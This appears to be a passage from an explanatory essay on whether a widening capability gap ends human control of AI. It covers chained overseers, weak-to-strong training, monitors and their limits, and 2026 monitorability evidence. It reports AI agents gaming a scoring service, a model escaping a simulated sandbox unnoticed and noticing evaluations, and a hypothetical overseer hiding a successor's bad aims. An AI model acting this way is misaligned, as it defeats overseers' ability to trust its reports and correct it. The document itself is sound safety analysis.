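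Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best when neither side has an advantage. As the overseer's advantage becomes enormous, the best number of steps for a gap of g points approaches g × ln(10)/400, or about one for every 174 points. Even then, the best number is only two for a gap of 400 points and about nine for a gap of 1,500. The analysis considers only equal steps, so unequal ones might do better.

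None of these success rates would be acceptable in other dangerous industries. Engels and colleagues note that American regulators want the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 per year. For a ten-step chain to fail less than once in 10,000 times, each step could fail no more than about once in 100,000. By the Elo formula, the overseer would need a 2,000-point lead over its opponent at every step.

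Companies would also have to repeat the process as they built new systems. If each attempt has a probability q of failing, and one failure means permanent loss of control, the number of attempts before the chance of still having control falls to a half is

ln(½) / ln(1 − q)

For q = 10 per cent, that is between six and seven attempts. The calculation is simplified, since a failed step might be recoverable and some attempts might be safer than others. It still means that estimates for a single chain understate the risk of relying on chains for decades.

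### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

An overseer can also influence a stronger system by training it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. The small model stood in for human overseers, and the strong one for a future system more capable than people.

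A strong model could simply learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. The hope is that it already has the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, and that imperfect labels are enough to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the PGR is 50 per cent.

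When a teacher at the level of GPT-2 trained GPT-4 on language tasks, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, raised the figure to nearly 80 per cent. In reward modelling, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent. This result matters most for oversight because companies use reward models to shape how chatbots behave.

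Burns and colleagues also tested a chain, with two models of intermediate size between the smallest and the largest, each teaching the next. Compared with direct teaching, this helped a lot with chess puzzles, where students' PGR had been low when the teacher was much weaker. It helped only slightly with language tasks and not at all with reward modelling. As in the Elo calculation, small steps aren't always better than one big one, but for a different reason. On language tasks and reward modelling, a wider gap between teacher and student hadn't reduced the PGR to begin with.

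The strong models picked up some of their teachers' mistakes. In some cases, a student's accuracy rose early in training and then fell as it learned to match the labels more closely. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which is a hopeful sign. But Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they could copy human mistakes more easily. The students in these experiments had also learned from text written by people who could do the tasks well, and no such text exists for abilities that no human has.

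Later results are mixed. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that in image recognition, the PGR fell steadily as the gap between teacher and student widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyzed the method mathematically and concluded that it is limited mainly by the quality of the weak model and by what the training rewards. It also recommended stopping training early, before the strong model fits the weak labels too closely.

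Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used this problem to test whether AI could do safety research. It reports that two researchers spent seven days adapting earlier methods to a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days on the same problem and recovered 97 per cent, for about $18,000. On other tasks, Claude's best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding.

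In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model, and found no significant improvement. They think they may not have drawn out the model's preferences well enough, but they also say that Claude's ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models it works with.

The agents couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and learn how much of the gap they had recovered. The service needed an answer key. People overseeing a system more capable than they are wouldn't have one, so they couldn't use this kind of search to find out which training method works.

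The agents also gamed the scoring. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. Others worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. They could detect the cheating because the methods were still easy for people to understand, but they expect the methods to become harder to understand if AI systems keep optimizing for results alone.

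In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude work on its own to train models that do better on public tests for failures such as deception and sycophancy. This is closer to what an overseer in a chain would have to do. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong training would let AI researchers work on problems without an answer key and start the bootstrapping that Christiano described.

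### Errors that build up

The simplest objection to a chain is that mistakes accumulate. If each system passes on 99 per cent of what people want, about 90 per cent remains after ten steps. If each passes on 90 per cent, only about 35 per cent remains. A pessimist would add that no system can be more trustworthy than the one that approved it.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that the first AI systems people defer to wouldn't need to be perfect at the start, because they might work on improving their own alignment and that of their successors. Teachers sometimes have pupils with better judgement than their own. Similarly, a system with mostly good aims could want its successor to have better ones.

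Suppose the first trusted system gives bad advice on 5 per cent of questions. After ten steps, that rate falls to about 0.5 per cent if each new system is a fifth less prone to bad advice than its overseer, but rises to 31 per cent if each is a fifth more prone. A fairly small difference at each step can therefore determine whether a chain corrects itself or gets worse. Redwood Research describes self-correction as a hope. The Claude agents that gamed their scores are a reason for caution, because a system that did the same with tests of its successor could report improvements that never happened.

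### Mistakes that overseers share

An overseer is most useful when it catches another system's mistakes, which it can't do if it would have made the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. Part of the difference may be that some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but an overseer that would choose the same wrong answer would still miss the mistake.

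This also affects how models grade each other. A model that checks answers against its own will accept a wrong answer that matches its own and reject a right answer to a question it gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated those that were more accurate. In a chain, every overseer has to judge a more capable model, so it could mark its successor's correct answers as wrong.

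Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether the problem grows with capability. Accurate models agree often just because they are both right, so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the simplest version, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of questions. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The researchers' version also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

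Across 130 models, κ rose with capability, even between models from different developers. Goel and colleagues also found that judges favoured models similar to themselves. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

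Similarity between teacher and student also reduces the benefits of weak-to-strong training. In 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, strong students improved more when their mistakes differed from the teacher's. A teacher that differs from the student has some knowledge the student lacks, and training can transfer it.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using overseers from different companies would do little to reduce shared mistakes. On the same set of questions, two models from one company agreed on their mistakes only about 2 percentage points more often than similarly accurate models from different companies. Higher accuracy increased agreement by more than that, and developers can't give up accuracy. Checks that work differently, such as running an experiment or using a proof checker, seem more promising. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, mostly about knowledge and reasoning,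 so they don't establish whether models also share blind spots about deception, which would be the most dangerous kind for a chain of overseers.

### One bad link

The analysis above treats failure as an accident. But if people wrongly trusted the third system in a chain, it could deliberately approve a fourth with the same hidden aims, which could then approve a fifth. Engels and colleagues' formula already counts the whole chain as a failure if one step fails, but it leaves out that these later overseers would have a reason to hide the failure. After an honest mistake, a later overseer might notice and report it.

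Christiano's proposals partly protect against this by keeping a person involved at every stage. Hugh rates a sample of Arthur's actions however capable Arthur becomes, and H keeps splitting questions and combining answers. In the chain that Engels and colleagues describe, each step depends on the overseer just below, so people who oversee only the first system would have to rely on its assessment of the second.

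Even weak human checks can catch a system that misbehaves often. Suppose people look at one action in ten and recognise a bad one only one time in 20. Each bad action then has a 0.5 per cent chance of being caught, but a system that took 1,000 of them would have a 99 per cent chance of being caught. A system that waited and took a single decisive action would have a 99.5 per cent chance of escaping detection. Checking more actions would help only if people had some chance of recognising the bad one, and the informed oversight problem shows how a system could choose one that they wouldn't recognise.

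## Whether a wider gap in ability ends human control

A chain of overseers can fail, but the claim in steps 5 and 6 of the argument is stronger. If nobody can control an AI system that nobody can explain, then people must lose control once AI systems are far enough ahead of them in ability, however careful people are. Whether that follows depends partly on how much control people need to keep.

### Grades of control

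Suppose a hospital lets an AI system order its drugs. The staff could have any of four grades of control over it.

| Grade | What the staff can do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | switch the system off | a switch that works, and another way to order drugs |
| Vetoing | refuse an order before it goes out | enough time, and the ability to recognise a bad order |
| Correcting | get the system to stop making a certain mistake | knowledge of the mistake, and a way to change the system |
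| Steering in detail | choose every drug, quantity and supplier | nearly everything the system knows |

Staff need to keep up with the system only if they want to steer it in detail, and people often give up that kind of control willingly. A driver who follows a navigation app no longer chooses the route, but she can still brake. If "control" in step 6 means steering, a fairly small capability gap is enough to end it, and people may not miss it. Losing control could be a disaster if the word means the ability to stop the system, but it is much less clear that a capability gap is enough to cause that loss.

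*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes the definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a large expert review of the evidence. Under that definition, people have lost control if at least one general-purpose AI system is running that nobody controls, and they could recover control only at extreme cost or not at all. A hospital that switches its system off and spends a difficult week ordering by phone has not lost control in this sense.

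Other definitions are broader. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, found disagreement about whether people could recover control and how intelligent the AI would have to be. They propose three degrees. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

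### Control or safety

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, collects arguments on whether advanced AI can be controlled and finds no rigorous proof either way. One argument is that people control tigers through intelligence rather than strength, so they may lose control if something smarter comes along. The comparison leaves out that tigers did not design people, choose what people would want or decide which tools to give them.

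Yampolskiy's own argument starts with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. He describes four types of control:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command, and stops at a gym because it believes that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

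As a self-driving car relies more on its own judgement, the passenger has less control, but the passenger's mistakes or bad intentions can also cause less harm. Yampolskiy concludes that people can either keep control or hand it to a machine that keeps them safe, but cannot have both control and safety. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and argues that partial safety is worthless when the possible harm includes extinction.

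This is a real trade-off, but it shows only that nobody can have both complete control and complete safety. The driver of an ordinary car can steer it into a wall, so the trade-off exists even without a gap in ability. The list also leaves out an arrangement that many people would choose, in which the car makes the decisions and the passenger can veto them, for example by saying "no, take me home" on the way to the gym.

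A wider gap would make that veto harder to use well. If the car had been right in the last thousand disagreements, the passenger would usually be foolish to overrule it in the next one, and she might have no way to recognise the time when the car was wrong.

Yampolskiy also quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who treats a gap in ability as only one of three conditions for a control problem. The AI must also have different interests from the people who switch it on, and it must want more resources than weaker agents hold. Gans adds that an AI would face the same problem if it switched on a more powerful AI. A system with its own aims could therefore have a reason not to build a more powerful one.

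### The law of requisite variety

A more general argument for step 6 comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, explained it with a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). One player, the disturbance, picks a row of a table. The other, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column. The entry where the row and column meet is the outcome, and the regulator tries to make the outcomes vary as little as possible. The table below has eight rows (disturbances) and two columns (responses), with the regulator's best choices in bold.

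| Disturbance | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | e |
| 2 | e | **a** |
| 3 | **b** | f |
| 4 | f | **b** |
| 5 | **c** | g |
| 6 | g | **c** |
| 7 | **d** | h |
| 8 | h | **d** |

Ashby assumes that no column contains the same outcome twice. Each outcome can then appear at most twice across two columns, so covering the eight rows takes at least 8/2 = 4 outcomes. A cleverer regulator with the same two responses could not get below four. A third response could lower the minimum to three.

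Ashby also stated the law in terms of entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable something is. Eight equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 3 bits. If D is the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, then

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

To see why, write H(D|R) for the uncertainty about D that remains for someone who knows R. Then

H(D) ≤ H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

The middle step uses the assumption about columns. For any given response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, so the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. In the example, the two responses have at most 1 bit of entropy, so the outcome has at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits, the entropy of four equally likely outcomes.

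Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, and summed it up as "only variety can destroy variety". A regulator is limited by how much information it can take in as well as by how many responses it has. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits per letter. Together they can send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the enemy's 10 million.

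A person who oversees thousands of fast AI agents is in a position similar to the general's. If control means having a suitable response to everything the agents might do, people have already lost it or soon will.

### When variety doesn't matter

But regulators rarely care about everything, and Ashby defines success as keeping the outcome within an acceptable set. In another exercise, a butler is expecting one of three guests. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. The butler needs only the gin and sherry to satisfy whoever comes, because gin suits Mrs B and sherry suits both men. He can ignore any other differences between the guests.

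*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a web page on Ashby's law, gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements. That is usually enough for it to find food and escape poisons in a complex environment.

Counting bits also ignores how much each one matters. Ashby calculated that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", because that was all the information one man could handle. He admitted that the future would have to test this claim. A dictator can order the invasion of a neighbouring country in a few words, even though he can't regulate what every baker does in the morning.

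An off switch is an extreme case. Add a third column to the table, "stop", in which all eight entries are "nothing happens". The regulator can now get the same outcome every time with a single response. Ashby excluded such tables at first because they make the game too easy to be interesting. He then extended the law to cover repeated outcomes by subtracting a further term, K:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − K − H(R)

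If a column can contain the same outcome eight times, K is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the minimum falls to zero. The law then sets no limit on the regulator, no matter how many actions the AI could have taken.

A hospital that stops every order gets no drugs. To benefit from the system, the staff have to stop the dangerous orders and allow the harmless ones. Each decision takes only one bit, but it has to be correct. Suppose one order in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of dangerous orders and 1 per cent of harmless ones. The staff would have to look into about 1,100 false alarms for every dangerous order the monitor catches. A more capable system could make its dangerous orders look more like harmless ones, which would make the decision harder even though the switch stayed just as simple.

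Ashby thought that the difficulty in controlling a large system usually comes from the variety of the disturbances rather than the system's size. A regulator that cannot increase its own capacity can succeed only by finding a constraint, a pattern that makes the disturbances less varied than they seem. People can also impose constraints. For example, a hospital could limit its system to ordering 500 approved drugs, with a maximum quantity of each, so that staff would not need a response to any other order.

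Constraints are less reliable against an opponent. A capable system with hostile aims might search for the one combination of approved drugs that the staff had not considered, whereas the gusts an autopilot has to handle occur by chance.

### Whether control requires a model

A later theorem seems to support step 5 more directly. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System*, argued that a good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. If this were true in the everyday sense of "model", people who could not model an AI system could not control it.

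The theorem is weaker than it sounds. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator assigns one action to each state of the system. If a regulator sometimes gets one outcome and sometimes another from the same state, it could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing the action that leads to the more common of the two, so it is not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore always gets the same outcome from the same state. If several actions lead to that outcome, the simplest regulator uses only one of them.

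Here, "model" means only that rule. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it follows such a rule, although it contains no account of how heat moves through a house. The rule can even assign the same action to every state, so a permanently locked door could count as a model of the people who try to open it. Low entropy also doesn't imply success in the ordinary sense, because a regulator that produced the same disaster every time would be optimal.

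The theorem therefore doesn't show that control requires an explanation. An overseer with an off switch needs a rule for when to press it, which can be as crude as the thermostat's, and information that distinguishes the states in which she should press it from the others. For the diamond in the vault, no rule based on the camera's picture alone can work, because perfect tampering leaves the picture unchanged.

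### Checking programs for harm

Some researchers have used the halting problem to try to prove that control is impossible. In 1936 Turing showed that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Suppose there were such a program, called Halts. A programmer could then write another, Contrary, which takes the code of any program P and uses Halts to predict whether P would stop if given its own code as input. Contrary runs forever if Halts predicts that P would stop, and stops if Halts predicts that P would run forever. When Contrary receives its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what Halts predicted, so Halts is wrong.

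Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, extend this to harm. Their proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a program, Harm, could decide correctly whether any program would harm people on any input.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
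3. The new program causes harm only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
4. Harm could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a program when there is reason to predict harm and letting it run otherwise. They conclude that no general procedure can do this, and that one AI therefore cannot guarantee that another poses no risk of catastrophe. Under Rice's theorem, a related result, no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that people might not even be able to tell whether a machine was superintelligent.

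The proof is correct, but it has little to do with a gap in ability. It applies to any machine that can run arbitrary programs, including Minsky's universal machine with 28 rules. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't start a nuclear war, and that people use phones anyway because they are confident of being safe in practice. They may be right to doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence, but the theorem doesn't show this.

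The proof also requires the guard to allow every harmless program. A guard who allows only programs that he has proved harmless never lets a harmful one through. The theorem implies only that he will sometimes turn away a harmless one. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), an earlier version of his paper, Yampolskiy notes that the result holds "only for arbitrary programs". *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) likewise notes that some algorithm may still solve the halting problem for some programs.

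Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before they stop. When they wrote their paper, nobody knew whether about 40 machines with only five states would ever stop. No method can settle this question for all machines, but in 2024 an online collaboration found methods that settled it for every remaining five-state machine, and a computer checked the proof.

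### Building only what people can check

The natural reply is that people don't have to run arbitrary programs and could build only those they can show are safe. Engineers already use formal verification to prove that safety-critical programs, such as those for train scheduling, meet a precise specification.

Alfonseca and colleagues answer that these techniques cover only very restricted programs and inputs. They argue that a superintelligence able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, and that a program restricted enough to verify could not help with these problems.

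Programmers can prove things about a particular program in any language, as Claude did for its Lean checker, so a general-purpose language is not an obstacle in itself. The input is a more serious problem, for the same reason that nobody has formally stated "this model is safe". For example, whether a drug order harms a patient depends on her allergies, her other medicines and what the nurse does next.

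So the reply defeats the theorem but does not provide a method for building safe and powerful AI. Everyone who could build a dangerous system would also have to accept the restriction. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that control fails worldwide if someone independently builds an equally capable system without the safeguards and distributes it widely. That would be a failure of law and cooperation, and could happen even if the first developer's proofs were perfect.

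### Directing people who know more

People regularly direct experts and institutions they don't understand, so a gap in knowledge doesn't always end control. But each of these cases relies on conditions an AI system may not meet.

A patient can't judge her surgeon's technique, but he probably wants her to recover, if only to protect his reputation. She can also ask a rival surgeon for a second opinion. If her surgeon is negligent, a court can award her damages and a regulator can take away his licence. With an AI system in the surgeon's place, she would have to rely on its training having given it the right motives. A second model might make the same mistakes as the first, as experiments on correlated errors suggest. A court could fine the company, but that would deter the model only if it cared about the fine.

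The shareholders of a large company know very little about what its employees do, but they can vote to replace its directors. This works because other people respect the vote. If a dismissed director refuses to leave, the bank soon stops accepting her signature. People could cut off an AI system's money and computers in the same way, as long as the banks and data centres did not depend on the system.

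An army is a closer comparison, because it has the means to overpower the government that commands it. Most governments keep control most of the time, but there have been many military coups. Officers usually have families and loyalties in the country they would be seizing. A commander who plans a coup needs others to join him, and any of them might report him. If the coup fails, they could all go to prison. Ten thousand copies of one AI model might need much less persuading to act together, and the threat of prison would not deter them.

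In other ways, an AI system is easier to control than any of these people. Developers can restore a model to an earlier state, repeat the same temptation a thousand times and read its activations, which no government can do with a general. Developers can also influence the model's motives. Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who accept that controlling a far more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape. But they point out that designers choose the system's goals, and that greater intelligence is not a threat if the system only tries to help people achieve their own goals.

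That reply depends on designers being able to give a system the goals they intend. If they can't check whether they have succeeded, people who compare the system to a loyal expert are assuming it is loyal, which is what they need to find out.

### Losing control without an escape

So far, loss of control has meant that an AI system resists people or escapes them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases in which people passively give up control, and gradual changes in which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

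Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that present trends and incentives might be enough for people to lose their influence over the main systems of society, without any single transformative advance in AI or any openly hostile system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sketches one way this could happen without a single system or event causing it. AI becomes capable enough for employers to use it widely, it displaces people from paid work, and many of them can no longer afford what they need to live.

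The hospital could lose control of its drug orders in a similar way. In the first year, its pharmacists can take over from the system within an hour. The system makes fewer mistakes than they do, so the hospital stops replacing those who retire. Competing hospitals do the same and cut their costs. Suppliers close their telephone lines because nobody uses them. Ten years later, the staff can still switch the system off, but doing so would leave patients without medicine.

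Under the Safety Report's definition, this could eventually count as loss of control, because regaining control would be extremely costly. But the system didn't have to deceive anyone, and the staff might be able to explain every order it had placed. Explaining the model better would not have helped, so this case counts against the idea in step 5 that control fails because explanation fails. The capability gap matters because it makes handing over the work the better choice at each stage.

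Such a loss leaves more time to react than a sudden escape. The hospital could keep some pharmacists in practice, as airlines do with pilots who mostly fly on autopilot. Kulveit and colleagues expect that preventing this loss across a whole society would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation, new research and ways to strengthen human influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, or if people rejected AI in some areas of life, the decline could stop well short of disempowerment.

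### What would have to go wrong together

A sudden and lasting loss of control would usually require three conditions at once: overseers cannot recognise the harm in time, the system's actions are too fast or too hard to reverse, and its goals differ from theirs. If overseers can recognise the harm in time, they can veto it, and if they can reverse it, they can correct mistakes afterwards. A system that shares their goals has no reason to hide its mistakes or resist being switched off.

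A catastrophe does not always require divergent goals. Stix and colleagues also count ordinary malfunctions as a possible cause, and they doubt that anyone can rule these out in advance. In 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The software was far less capable than the people looking for the fault, but it acted faster than they could. They regained control only after the money was lost, and they could do so because the program did not resist them.

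*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios and treats this as a reason to keep monitoring the abilities that would make them possible. It also warns that overestimating the risk could distract regulators from more immediate harms.

A wider gap most directly worsens the first condition. The further a system is ahead of its overseers, the more kinds of harm it can cause without their recognising it, and the better it may be at making a bad plan look good. The effect is smallest where results are easy to see. For example, people can tell whether the power has gone out even if they don't understand how the system running the grid made its decision.

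The gap affects the second condition less directly, because speed and reversibility depend heavily on what people allow a system to do. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where people use it, what resources it can reach and which actions it may take without permission. For example, a bank could hold every large payment for a day without knowing anything about the model that requested it. But a more capable system is more useful with fewer limits, so its owners have more reason to remove them. The system may also be better at getting around the limits or persuading somebody to lift them.

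A wider gap in ability makes divergent goals harder to detect and more dangerous, but it doesn't by itself make a system's goals diverge from people's. A more capable model might even understand better what people want, although it would not necessarily act on that understanding. A drug-ordering system that gives slightly too much weight to cost can do limited harm if it must choose from an approved list and a pharmacist can recognise a poor substitute. The same weighting would be much more dangerous in a system that also ran the suppliers, wrote the approved list and far exceeded the pharmacist's knowledge of medicines.

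## How wide the gap is in 2026

A wider gap in ability makes harm harder to recognise, but no single figure measures how wide the gap is. Some figures from 2026 concern capability, others understanding (how much people know about why models act as they do), and others control (how reliably people and their tools catch and stop harmful actions). Barez and colleagues use "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. This gap can widen even while understanding improves, if capability improves faster.

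### What models can do

AI models are outgrowing the tests used to measure their capability. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and METR thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But METR didn't have enough hard tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR (2026) also reports that AI agents can rebuild complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks.

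Anthropic has a similar problem with its own tests. Its best tests of research tasks have saturated, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), meaning that models score too high for the tests to separate a good model from a better one.

More capable models also help to build their successors. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw a private version of that document. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

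### Low risk, mainly because of limited ability

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model has aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was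 weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described the review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

A model might fail to cause a catastrophe because it can't, because it isn't inclined to, or because people would stop it. METR bases its agreement mostly on the model's limited capability, and its doubts are about how well people understand and control the model.

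Models' limited capabilities help keep the risk low, but this protection weakens as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of having dangerous aims, a 1 per cent chance of being able to carry them out, and a 50 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards. If these are independent, the risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 2,000. Now suppose that its successor is equally likely to have dangerous aims and faces the same safeguards, but has a 50 per cent chance of being able to carry those aims out. The risk rises to one in 40, although nothing has gone wrong with the alignment training. A more capable model might also be better at getting past the safeguards, which would raise the risk further.

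People also need to know how capable a model is before they can rely on its limits, and saturated tests make that harder. Anthropic says its assessment is limited partly because models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and because relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from automated R&D was also low for the July models, but METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

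### Models are getting harder to monitor

Companies commonly use one model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

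One of these properties is that models have had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gives a monitor something to read. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports AISI's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes. These figures measure capability, but they also affect understanding, because a model that can solve more without writing out its reasoning leaves less for others to read.

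AISI also measured control more directly by telling models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. This was in the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, with the model's safeguards off. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, which the 45 per cent figure excludes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The newest model AISI tested succeeded in 32 per cent of its attempts, so the rate doesn't rise with every new model.

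In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, which makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind also acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked drop in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

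### Nine monitors that didn't know what to look for

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, September 2026) found a cause of oversight failure other than the overseer being weaker than the system it oversees, the explanation AISI's findings seem to support. The study tested nine language models as monitors for a chatbot service that has to keep its customers' data separate. When a user asks for a personal detail and the chatbot gives one, the monitor reads the exchange and either approves it or blocks it as a leak of another customer's data.

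Suppose a user asks a chatbot for her delivery address and it gives her another customer's. The exchange looks normal, so no monitor can recognise the leak from that text alone. The mistake would be obvious if the chatbot had answered "O+", a blood type.

Xu scores monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks they block and the share of clean exchanges they approve. If P₀ is the probability that a monitor approves a clean exchange and P₁ the probability that it approves a leak, then

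balanced accuracy = ½[(1 − P₁) + P₀] = ½ + ½(P₀ − P₁) ≤ ½ + ½TV

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest value of P₀ − P₁ that any monitor could achieve. It is 0 if leaks look exactly like clean exchanges and 1 if some test can separate them perfectly. If half of the leaks look normal and half are like the blood type, TV is 0.5, so even a superintelligence could not score above 75 per cent.

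The monitors ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the best models of late 2026. When every leak looked normal, they scored about 50 per cent, which was the best possible. When every leak was obvious, a 20-line program scored 100 per cent, while the monitors averaged 60.9. They fell 30 to 49 points short, and Xu detected no link between the shortfall and a model's capability.

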